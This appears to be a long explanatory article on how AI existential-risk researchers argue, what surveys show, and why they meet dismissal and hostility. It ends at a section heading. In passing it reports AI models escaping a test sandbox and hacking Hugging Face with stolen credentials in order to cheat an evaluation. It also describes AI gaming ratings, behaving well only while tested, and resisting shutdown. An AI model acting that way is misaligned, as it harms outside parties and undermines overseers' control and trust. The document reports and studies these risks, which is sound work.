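# How AI existential-risk researchers are perceived, and why they meet hostility

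## Who warns that AI could end humanity, and what do they argue?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI systems will kill everyone or cause a permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. Existential-risk researchers study this possibility or warn about it. Some work at the companies that build the most capable systems, others at universities, nonprofits and campaign groups. They agree that the danger is real enough to act on now, but on little else. Their estimates of the odds range from around 5 percent to near certainty, and their proposals range from closer outside inspection to an international ban.

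Company staff have lately drawn the most attention. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, Evan Hubinger leads a team that looks for ways the company's own safety methods could fail. Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, employ people in similar jobs. Their field, AI safety, covers preventing any serious harm from AI, so many safety researchers study threats such as cyberattacks or biological weapons and seldom work on extinction.

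Much of the warning's academic standing comes from Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 to talk freely about the risks. Bengio, of the University of Montreal, shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, with Hinton. Russell, at Berkeley, co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. A flyer from the campaign group PauseAI quotes Russell's 2023 forecast: "If we pursue our current approach, then we will eventually lose control."

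The nonprofits are small and differ in approach. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, did early theoretical work on the problem and now mostly argues for a halt. METR measures what AI systems can do without human help. Redwood Research develops ways to get useful work out of a system that might be working against its operators. The campaigners are PauseAI, the lobbying group ControlAI, and the Future of Life Institute, which organizes open letters. All three endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a call to keep humans in charge of AI, along with allies from well outside the technology industry, including the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, and the Congress of Christian Leaders.

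### Earlier warnings

Alan Turing speculated in 1951 that machines might one day take control. The argument in its present form owes most to *Superintelligence* (2014) by Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability at almost every intellectual task. Bostrom argued that such a system could be extremely capable and still pursue almost any goal, however trivial, and that the first one might gain a lasting advantage over everybody else.

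People found the subject odd for years. In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, recall that people who spoke of it seriously in 2015 got puzzled looks. They are describing their own reception, so their account may reflect some grievance.

ChatGPT's release in late 2022 changed the audience for these warnings. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter that called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Bengio and Elon Musk signed it. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, did not. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and other AI ethics researchers, who study the harms AI does now, objected that the letter neglected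 present misuse in favor of hypothetical threats. The newspaper adds that "AI doomer" became, over time, a disparaging name for anyone who warned of extinction.

Two months after the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This time Altman and Amodei signed, along with Hinton, Bengio and Russell. A likely reason is that the statement committed its signatories to little. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* notes that it stressed the risk without calling for restrictions.

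In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. A month later, the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was strong public support for building it and broad scientific consensus that developers could do so safely. The AI Safety Newsletter counted more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates.

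### The argument in four premises

Most versions of the warning, whether they fill a book or a social media post, reduce to four claims.

1. AI will surpass human abilities.
2. Those abilities would bring decisive power in the world.
3. Training may not give such systems the goals that their developers intend.
4. Systems with the wrong goals would seek resources and resist correction, and people would not stop them in time.

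If all four hold, humanity could lose control of its future and perhaps go extinct. None of them requires an AI to be conscious or to hate anyone.

Many AI companies aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches humans across most intellectual work. The first worry, about ability, is that progress would not stop there. An AI that can do an AI researcher's job can help build its successor, which can help build the next one. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by more than a thousand employees of AI companies, says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. One signatory, Shantanu Jain of OpenAI, added that AI already performs superhuman feats of software engineering and makes breakthroughs in mathematics.

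The people who warn of extinction expect the danger to come from future, more intelligent systems. Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose resignation made headlines in September 2026, told CNN that current models carry no risk of extinction because they are not intelligent enough to outsmart people to that degree, as International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* reported. The argument's premise is a forecast and has to be judged as one, so the relative harmlessness of today's products neither refutes nor supports it.

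The argument that AI could end humanity assumes that greater intelligence can bring decisive power. Quartz reports that Amodei imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of systems, each smarter than a Nobel laureate, working at machine speed and coordinating flawlessly. They would gain power by familiar means, such as hacking, money and scientific discovery. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents (systems that act on their own over many steps) could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would be a disaster, but it would fall well short of the decisive power that the argument assumes.

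Researchers discuss the claim about training under the name alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. Alignment is difficult partly because developers use an automated process that adjusts billions of numbers until the system's outputs score well, rather than writing its behavior line by line. The score may be a poor measure of what anyone wanted. For example, a company that wants a customer-service chatbot to solve problems might train it to earn high customer ratings, and the chatbot may learn to promise refunds that nobody will pay. Someone would notice that within a week, but a system that could tell when it was being tested might behave well until the test was over. The Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reports Hubinger's public view that Anthropic is trying its best, but does not yet have a plan to solve alignment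 for superintelligence and is not clearly on track to find one.

An AI with the wrong goals need not be dangerous if people can switch it off, so the argument also relies on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would all have reason to preserve themselves and gain resources. Russell gives the example of a robot whose only task is to fetch coffee. It has no fear of death, but it has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, because then it could not fetch the coffee. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, reached a similar conclusion in an interview that Yudkowsky and Soares quote. He said that unless developers program the first AGIs correctly, natural selection will favor systems that put their own survival first. Unlike Russell's argument, this one doesn't require a system that plans, only many systems and a process that keeps some and discards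 others.

The last premise contains two claims, one about what a misaligned system would try to do and one about whether it would succeed. A system might resist correction and fail. Its success depends on how much power its abilities give it, so anyone who doubts that intelligence converts easily into power also has reason to doubt the predicted outcome.

Even people who accept the outline of the argument disagree about its details. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, his January 2026 essay on AI's risks, Amodei wrote that the pessimistic case contains a "hidden assumption" that an AI would pursue one narrow goal to the exclusion of everything else. A commenter in the LessWrong forum discussion *On The Adolescence of Technology* replied that this was a conclusion the pessimists had carefully argued for, not an assumption.

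The strength of the conclusion also depends on the word "may" in the premise about training. With "may", the conclusion is that there is a risk. Yudkowsky and Soares make the much stronger claim that current methods will almost certainly fail to instill the intended goals, so they write "everyone dies" where others write "could".

### The odds they give

Researchers compare their estimates of p(doom), the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Hubinger's estimate, for example, is more than 10 percent within the next decade.

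Small differences in confidence about the four premises produce large differences in the overall probability. Someone who gives each premise an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, ends up at about 41 percent, while someone who gives each a 50 percent chance ends up at about 6 percent.

The published figures also measure different things, so they shouldn't be compared as if they were estimates of the same probability. Hubinger's is for AI killing all humans. According to the news outlet Zeteo, Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that 10 percent was a reasonable estimate for extinction, apparently without specifying a time period. Amodei has given 10 to 25 percent for something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization", which could stop short of extinction. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, answered "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" for extinction within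 a year of something like human-level AI.

Yudkowsky and Soares, who collected several of the figures in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, think the executives' estimates are, if anything, too low, though they concede that the figures are guesses and may be nonsense. They note that bridge engineers generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years. The comparison works well as an argument about how much risk a profession should tolerate, but it is weaker as an argument about how large the risk from AI is, because engineers have thousands of bridges to learn from and nobody has a record of superintelligences.

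In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling cosmic dice with fixed odds. He argues that the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do. On this view, a p(doom) is partly a forecast of how people will act, so a person could say 20 percent and still believe that the risk would be far lower in a careful world.

### July to September 2026

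Four events moved the warnings from specialist forums to the front pages.

In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its most capable models had broken out of an isolated testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. WTOP News' *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026) reports OpenAI's account that the models, running with reduced safeguards, used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, and went to "extreme lengths" to get information that would let them cheat on an evaluation. Anthropic disclosed a less severe incident of its own at about the same time.

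People who hold the four-premise argument saw the intrusion as a small example of instrumental convergence, in which a trivial goal led the models to search for access and resources. The intrusion is real but partial evidence. The models did treat other people's computers as means to an end, but nothing in OpenAI's account shows that they had lasting aims of their own, and the two companies contained the intrusion.

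*Pacing the Frontier*, published on July 28, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that would make it possible to slow automated AI research. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) counted more than 1,200 signatories two days after publication. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

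Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, so his work had made the systems more capable rather than guarding against them. In a thread on X, he wrote that the people who build AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that both companies were racing toward superintelligence anyway. The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

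Coxon's evidence concerned beliefs and incentives, not specific misconduct. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reported that he had been at Anthropic for only four months and had not seen it compromise safety to beat competitors, but feared what the pressure to win would do later. Colleagues supported his account of the beliefs. LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that Samuel Marks, also of Anthropic, wrote that AI developers think their technology could cause human extinction, possibly within a few years, and that more senior employees are generally more concerned. Hubinger gave his figure of more than 10 percent in the same exchange. The Indian Express then attributed that belief to Coxon, a small sign of how quickly different people's warnings were confused. Members of Congress from both parties called for investigations.

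In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up AI research and because the Hugging Face incident showed a kind of misalignment that could be catastrophic in a more capable system. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators, such as METR, access similar to an employee's. He also proposed limits on the pace of progress, first among companies in democratic countries and then worldwide. Altman and Musk quickly agreed with him in public.

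### Ban, pause or pace

Those who warned about AI that September appeared united but still disagreed over what to do. *Pacing the Frontier* calls for the means to slow down later, not for a slowdown now, and The Decoder observed that the signatories did not agree with each other. John Schulman, chief scientist of the company Thinking Machines, wanted laboratories to start designing the mechanisms themselves before the government got involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that survival requires coordination to slow the race. Coxon went further and raised the idea of a temporary ban on improving model capabilities. A declaration on the campaign page *Say No To Reckless AI* would also rule out systems that can replicate themselves or resist shutdown.

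Advocates of restraint argue that safety work takes time, and that if AI capabilities advance faster than safety work at any stage, developers will build something they cannot control. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* adds that this holds even if AI systems do most of the alignment research, because they too need time.

The camps disagree about when extra time would be useful. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of that period were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about dangerous ones. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argues that today's models are informative, so an extra year or two would be well spent. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that the companies have a workable plan for using that time. If they are right, slowing development would delay the catastrophe but not prevent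 it.

### Disagreement, dismissal and hostility

Connor Leahy, the US director of ControlAI, said in The Straits Times' *Inside the snowballing conversations at AI companies about a doomsday* that many of these people had long avoided speaking publicly because they were scared of seeming too alarmist or extreme. Reactions to such warnings can include both good objections and insults, and it is easy to mistake one for the other.

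Disagreement addresses the claim itself. After OpenAI's disclosure in July, Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, told reporters that it was wrong to describe an AI as having gone rogue, because people had decided to switch off specific safeguards and the system had followed the instructions in its prompt. Whether or not his account is fair, it gives a reason that someone could check.

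Dismissal sets the claim aside without answering it. Amodei provides an example, although he complains of being accused of "doomerism" himself. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that in a January 2026 essay he described the doomerism of 2023 and 2024 as often using language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction". That comparison does not address any of the four premises. The example is mild because he went on to argue about the risks at length in the same essay.

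Hostility is an attack on people's motives, character or standing. When Zeteo listed nine insiders who had spoken out in the days around Coxon's resignation, it mocked most of them. It suggested that Hubinger, whose job includes alignment, must have been spending his work hours on something more important. Drake Thomas of Anthropic had written of burning his equity to the ground for a better chance of human survival, and Zeteo asked whether he and his colleagues would do so once the company's stock offering brought in billions. Zeteo did not dispute the warning, but it faulted the nine for coming late to one that it said critics of AI had been giving for years.

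## How many AI researchers share the worry?

The insiders who spoke out in September 2026 were self-selected, so their statements don't show how common their view is among AI researchers. Surveys are better evidence, but two of the largest seem to contradict each other. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) found that about 3 percent of AI researchers name existential risk as their greatest worry about AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) found that between 38 and 51 percent, depending on the wording of the question, give at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

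Both findings can be true, because O'Donovan and colleagues asked for a top worry and Grace and colleagues asked for a probability. A researcher might see a 10 percent chance that AI will end humanity one day but worry most about fake videos because they are already here. O'Donovan and colleagues would count that researcher under misinformation, while Grace and colleagues would include the same person in the 38 to 51 percent.

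AI Impacts found roughly this pattern when it put both kinds of question to one sample. The research project repeated its probability survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian financial outlet Portfolio, 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to extinction or something comparable. Yet 83 percent thought that AI's help in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while only 46 percent thought the same of a powerful AI with the wrong goals.

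The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly judged that 18 out of 24 AI risks each had a more than 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. But when they named their top three concerns, no more than 27 percent chose any one risk, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. If their choices had been spread evenly, 12.5 percent would have chosen each risk. A catastrophe in this study could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so the figures don't show how many experts fear extinction.

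### Where the 3 percent comes from

O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London found researchers to survey through arXiv, an online repository where scientists post papers, often before peer review. They collected 43,325 articles posted between January 2020 and February 2024 in the categories of artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision, and language. These articles had 165,226 authors. The team emailed a random sample of 99,516 of them and kept the survey open from June 20 to July 22, 2024. 7,595 people started the survey, 5,318 finished it, and the team analyzed 4,260 responses.

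That response rate is low by either count. The team's own figure, 7.6 percent, includes everyone who started the survey. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, gives 4 percent in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a defense of the rival survey's methods, and her figure matches the share of invited authors whose responses the team used. The sample is also broad, including scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it, and 77 percent of respondents worked in universities or research organizations.

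The question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" drew 3,718 written answers. Software failed to sort them usefully, so the team did so by hand. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the main coder, Karanam, describes spending a summer reading them. The final scheme had 51 categories, and each answer could be assigned up to three. Malicious use was the most common at 10.6 percent, followed by misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and jobs (7.1).

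The answers were spread across so many subjects that a small share doesn't mean researchers think a subject is unimportant. Existential risk got 3.4 percent, or about 126 people. Environmental damage got 1.3 percent, and privacy, which AI researchers are unlikely to dismiss, got only 4.0 percent.

The figure also depends on how broadly one defines existential risk. Four neighboring categories contain related fears: alignment and control (4.0 percent), advanced AI (2.0), unspecified safety (1.6) and disempowerment (1.0). Adding these to the 3.4 percent gives 12.0 percent, but that sum counts an answer once for each of these codes it received, so the true share could be anywhere from 4 to 12 percent.

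Some of those answers probably don't belong in the total. The team's example for advanced AI reads, in full, "I think the most interesting one is AGI", which doesn't express a fear of extinction. But its example for disempowerment describes people eventually losing power as AI systems become more capable and independent, and many existential-risk researchers would count that. Karanam accepts that the 3 percent "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about controlling future AI.

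The researchers' main worries varied with their beliefs about AGI. Fifty-one percent agreed that AGI is inevitable, and 24 percent disagreed. Existential risk or alignment was the top worry for 5 percent of those who agreed, compared with 1 percent of those who disagreed, while hype was the top worry for 2 percent and 10 percent respectively. This makes sense, since someone who doesn't expect AI to surpass human abilities has little reason to fear the consequences. But those who believed in AGI didn't necessarily fear it, and they were also much more likely to want AI development to go as fast as possible.

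O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than as a potential superintelligence. Their open question can't support that much. It reveals only what people worry about most, and half of the same respondents called AGI inevitable. (The survey left AGI undefined, so some of them may have meant something much tamer than superintelligence.)

Working in a firm mattered less. Karanam found that about the same share of people in industry and academia named existential risk. People in firms were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks, and 7 percent of them worried most about hype, compared with 4 percent in universities. They also named jobs a little more often, at 9 percent compared with 7. The firms include companies of any kind, so these figures don't test Samuel Marks's claim that more senior people at AI developers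 are generally more concerned.

### Four ways to ask about extinction

AI Impacts looked for its researchers at the field's most selective venues. In October 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published at five leading conferences or in one leading journal, offered them payment, and heard back from 2,778, or 15 percent. Everybody received a question about "extremely bad" long-run outcomes. Each person also received one of three questions about extinction, assigned at random. Grace and colleagues report these results:

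| Question | What respondents put a probability on | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any cause | AI advances leading to human extinction or a similarly permanent, severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Loss of control | The same outcome, because people cannot control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| 100 years | The "any cause" outcome, within the next century | 655 | 5% | 41% |
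| Extremely bad | A long-run outcome such as extinction, assuming that machines come to outdo people at every task | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

The "loss of control" figure is higher than the "any cause" figure, even though losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could end humanity. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual gave inconsistent answers, but the result suggests that mentioning a specific danger makes the outcome seem more likely.

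Framing has a much larger effect on answers about timing. The combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outdo people at every task by 2047, but didn't reach 50 percent for every occupation until 2116, even though occupations consist of tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, cites this gap as a sign of how much framing can change experts' answers.

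The format of the answer also affects the estimates. In a 2023 study by another group, some respondents first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their extinction probabilities were almost a million times lower. AI Impacts replies that this effect has been found only once, and that someone whose real guess was one in a million would enter 0 or 1 percent, not 5. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show that 5 percent is a considered estimate. The surveys are good evidence that many researchers won't call the risk negligible, but they don't reliably measure how large those researchers think it is.

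It is also unclear which outcome respondents had in mind. The questions combined extinction with permanent disempowerment, though headlines in January 2024 reported a 5 percent chance that AI would wipe out humanity. Grace concedes that respondents may have put little of their probability on literal extinction, since some wrote in other disasters. In a 2022 study that asked only about extinction by 2100, the median estimate was 3 percent among AI experts and 0.38 percent among superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events.

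AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes its December 2024 results in its subtitle as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The median answer to the "any cause" question rose from 5 to 10 percent, but much of that rise reflects respondents' use of round numbers. In 2023, 47 percent of them had already answered 10 percent or more, so only a few percent more had to do so for the median to reach 10. The mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 percent. The response rate fell to 10 percent, so a change in who answered could also account for some of the rise.

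### The quarrel over the AI Impacts survey

In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, several researchers objected to the 2023 survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), read the questions and declined to take part. He said many came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that some required respondents to assume that machines will one day outdo people at everything.

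Dietterich is right that the "extremely bad" question contains an assumption. But the three extinction questions don't contain it, and they produced somewhat higher figures, so the assumption can't have inflated the results.

Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam did take part and regretted it, because the survey never specified how AI would drive humanity extinct. This is a better objection, because a number without a mechanism shows that a researcher is uneasy but not that they have worked through the argument. Dietterich likewise doubted that most respondents had done a careful risk analysis. Grace largely agrees that the forecasts are unreliable. In the AI Impacts defense, she claims only that the answers disprove the common assumption that nobody who works in AI is worried.

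Critics also suspect that worried people were more likely to respond. Self-selection can have a large effect. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a Harvard audience answered an adapted version of the "any cause" question before the speakers began, and their median answer was between 40 and 60 percent.

Grace answers that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that about 95 percent of those who answered any question finished the survey. She also found that respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5 percent, the same as respondents overall.

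That comparison is strong evidence that enthusiasts didn't produce the result. It does less to rule out bias from the absence of people like Dietterich, who didn't take part because they disliked the questions. When AI Impacts asked non-respondents to the 2024 survey why they hadn't taken part, only twelve answered, and two gave reasons of this kind. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, pointed out that the survey also left out the leading AI ethics conferences. Because 85 percent of the invited researchers didn't respond, nobody can say exactly how much these gaps affected the result. The uncertainty is even greater for the study by O'Donovan and colleagues.

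Some researchers suggested that AI Impacts' funding influenced its survey questions. The group has received money from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds, both of which have ties to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and calculation to do the most good and has put a lot of effort into AI risk.

Grace replied that funding for such work is easy to find, so she has little incentive to please anyone, and that much of the money goes to respondents to reduce bias. She wrote that it would be strange to spend $100,000 on reducing bias and then feel obliged to reintroduce it. She also pointed to her own essay on reasons to doubt that AI will cause extinction.

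Her incentives may be weaker than the critics think, but funders can also influence a survey by choosing to support people who already find its topic important. That seems to have happened here, though it explains the choice of questions better than it explains the answers. O'Donovan and colleagues also asked a question that suited their interests. They present their 3 percent as a "corrective" to AI safety's interest in speculative risks, and they urge policymakers to work on present harms instead.

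### Optimists who see a danger

AI researchers appear more optimistic in other surveys. Pew Research Center polled 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and compared them with 1,013 people it classed as AI experts. According to Portfolio, 56 percent of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17 percent of the public. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 87 percent of the researchers they surveyed thought AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks.

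Researchers can be this optimistic and still rate the danger as high. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 68 percent of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and 48 percent of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance. Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard found something similar when they surveyed 2,352 AI scientists for a 2025 paper, which O'Donovan and colleagues consider more robust than the AI Impacts work. Bao's team used a statistical method to group respondents by their pattern of answers. The largest group, 40.9 percent, saw both high risks and high benefits, and only 20.6 percent were simply positive.

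Researchers who see a danger don't necessarily want AI progress to slow down. In December 2024, 72 percent of AI Impacts' respondents wanted more safety research. But when asked what pace of progress would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34 percent chose faster, 34 percent slower and 29 percent the current speed.

### Which parts of the argument they accept

In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues also asked about individual premises of the case for existential risk. One was that AI systems could take over nearly all research and make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave this argument an even chance of being broadly correct. Respondents also saw a summary of Stuart Russell's account of the alignment problem, that an advanced AI gives you exactly what you ask for and not what you want. Fifty-four percent called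 this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on now than other problems.

They were more doubtful about power-seeking, the trait on which the prediction of a takeover most depends. The survey listed eleven traits that some advanced AI systems might have in 2043, and the median respondent thought only one, taking actions to attain power, was less likely than not.

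O'Donovan and colleagues report that in AAAI's survey of 475 members, 76 percent thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. Someone could hold this view and still expect AGI to arrive by another method.

In 2023, 55 percent of AI researchers surveyed told Grace and colleagues that people's concerns about future AI risks come to a large extent, or almost entirely, from misunderstandings of AI research. Almost half the profession puts the chance of disaster at 10 percent or more, yet the profession also tends to think that other people's fears are ill-informed. These views don't strictly conflict, since a fear can be partly justified and still rest on bad reasons. But they may help explain why a researcher who speaks publicly about extinction can't count on support even from colleagues who privately give it a sizable probability.

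### Most of the evidence is older than the events of 2026

All the large surveys predate the Hugging Face intrusion and Coxon's resignation. O'Donovan and colleagues collected their answers in the summer of 2024, Pew in the same year, and AI Impacts in December 2024. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026), which compares 76 AI practitioners with 212 members of the public, was published in November 2026 but uses responses from 2025. AI Impacts warns that its sample probably contains too few researchers from the leading companies, which publish less than they used to.

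The more recent interviews suggest growing concern about AI that improves AI. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The sample was small, and some of it came from the companies closest to automating AI research. The interviews also deserve the same caution as Grace's survey because Krueger is chief executive of Evitable, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI (L.A. Times, *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026).

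Between October 1 and 9, 2026, the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers who had written AI papers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30.4 percent found it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3 percent found it somewhat plausible. Only 7.8 percent found it not at all plausible. Still, 48.5 percent expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good, and most thought the main dangers lay in how people would use AI.

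Almost 40 percent wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which appears to describe the same poll, reports that more than half wanted to slow or stop it. This is well above the 34 percent who preferred a slower pace in December 2024, as one would expect if that summer's events had changed people's minds. But the questions differed, and with only 103 respondents, any of these figures could be off by about 10 points either way by chance, even if Cybernews had picked the researchers at random.

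## What do software engineers and AI company staff say about the people who warn?

No large survey has measured how likely software engineers think AI is to cause human extinction. Surveys of developers usually cover which AI tools they use and whether they fear for their jobs. Two surveys from before ChatGPT's release came closer to the subject.

In January 2018 Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveyed more than 100,000 developers and asked about AI for the first time, according to Stack Overflow's *The 2018 Developer Survey Results are Live* (2018). Respondents chose the most dangerous aspect of advanced AI from four options. ADTmag (2018) reported that the most common choice was algorithms making important decisions, narrowly ahead of AI surpassing human intelligence. Dice's *Artificial Intelligence Doesn't Scare Developers* (2018) reported that about 28 percent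 considered AI surpassing human intelligence the main danger, while about 23 percent considered it the most exciting prospect. Seventy-two percent of respondents were more excited about AI's possibilities than worried about its dangers, and 19 percent were more worried than excited.

Stack Overflow commented that there was "not much serious worry about Skynet", the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. That seems inconsistent with a near tie for first place among the dangers, but anyone who answered had to pick one, so 28 percent isn't the share who were actually afraid. The respondents were also all users of a single website. Stack Overflow reported that over 90 percent of them were men and about three quarters of the professionals were under 35.

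Two years earlier, the research firm Evans Data surveyed 550 developers. More than three quarters thought robots and AI would be a great benefit to mankind, and a little over 60 percent thought they could be a disaster, according to Dice's *Why Some Software Developers Fear A.I* (2016). So more than a third must have held both views, much like the AI researchers who see high risks and high benefits. But "disaster" could mean anything from mass unemployment to extinction.

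Surveys since ChatGPT's release have asked more practical questions. Developers seemed rather optimistic in *Artificial Intelligence*, part of a 2023 survey by the programming-tool maker JetBrains, but only people who chose to continue past the main questionnaire answered the AI questions. Stack Overflow (2025) reported that 64 percent of developers did not see AI as a threat to their jobs, down from 68 percent the year before. Web developers in a survey summarized by CyberMaterial ranked job displacement as the top AI risk, and also worried about military uses, the environment and security.

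The closest recent evidence about attitudes to extinction risk comes from managers. Gartner's *CIOs and AI fears* reports on a poll of chief information officers, who run their companies' technology. Few worried about AI as an existential threat, although most supported global efforts to reduce its risks.

Academic studies of developers and online forums don't show what engineers think of the people who warn about AI. In the interviews for *I Don't Use AI for Everything* (2024), 12 developers described AI as just a tool, but they were explaining why it wouldn't replace programmers. *Excitements and Concerns in the Post-ChatGPT Era* (2023) used software to sort Reddit comments about AI by topic. Art accounted for 745 comments and job automation for 581, and the possibility of a self-aware AI also drew a lot of attention. The commenters were general Reddit users, not a sample of engineers.

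Individual threads on programmers' forums are even weaker evidence. Some commenters call the warnings a publicity stunt, and others ask what a sincere warning would have to look like. Nobody knows how many silent readers agree with either, so the rest of the evidence comes from named people and small groups, many of them at AI companies.

### The insiders who laughed

After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, the BBC interviewed several people who had worked at companies such as OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind and who doubted that AI would cause mass death. Some of the reactions were just "Lol" and "Haaaaaa", according to the Albanian news site Mesazhi's summary of the interviews, *Jo të gjithë punonjësit e AI-së besojnë se inteligjenca artificiale mund të zhdukë njerëzimin* ("Not all AI workers believe that artificial intelligence could wipe out humanity").

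The laughter was dismissive and may have had something to do with status, but the interviewees also gave reasons. A former OpenAI employee who had known Coxon there found his fears exaggerated because he offered so little detail or evidence. Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, argued that there is no real evidence that AI models will inevitably pursue goals that lead to people's deaths.

Fraser's objection works better against some warnings than others. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that catastrophe is close to certain with current methods, so they need to explain why models would almost inevitably go wrong. Evan Hubinger doesn't need to show that, because he only puts the chance that AI kills everyone at more than 10 percent.

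Rishub Jain, who spent seven years at DeepMind, explained the laughter differently. He told the BBC that the warnings were old and that AI workers hadn't suddenly started thinking the week before that AI would kill everyone. People who find the public alarm a little funny can still work on preventing harm from AI, as Jain does. This year he founded Sampura Research, an AI safety company. He considers the experts' debate much more nuanced than the headlines, and he named more concrete risks, such as users or hackers getting around a model's safety restrictions.

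Even Hugging Face, the victim of July's intrusion, joked about it. Its website briefly had a document telling AI agents to get their high score somewhere else, since there was no need to hack the company. Mesazhi reports in the same article that people in the industry called the intrusion a wake-up call, and that more than 100 people who work in AI signed a letter asking for outside evaluators with meaningful independence from the developers.

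### Too vague, too old, too much like fiction

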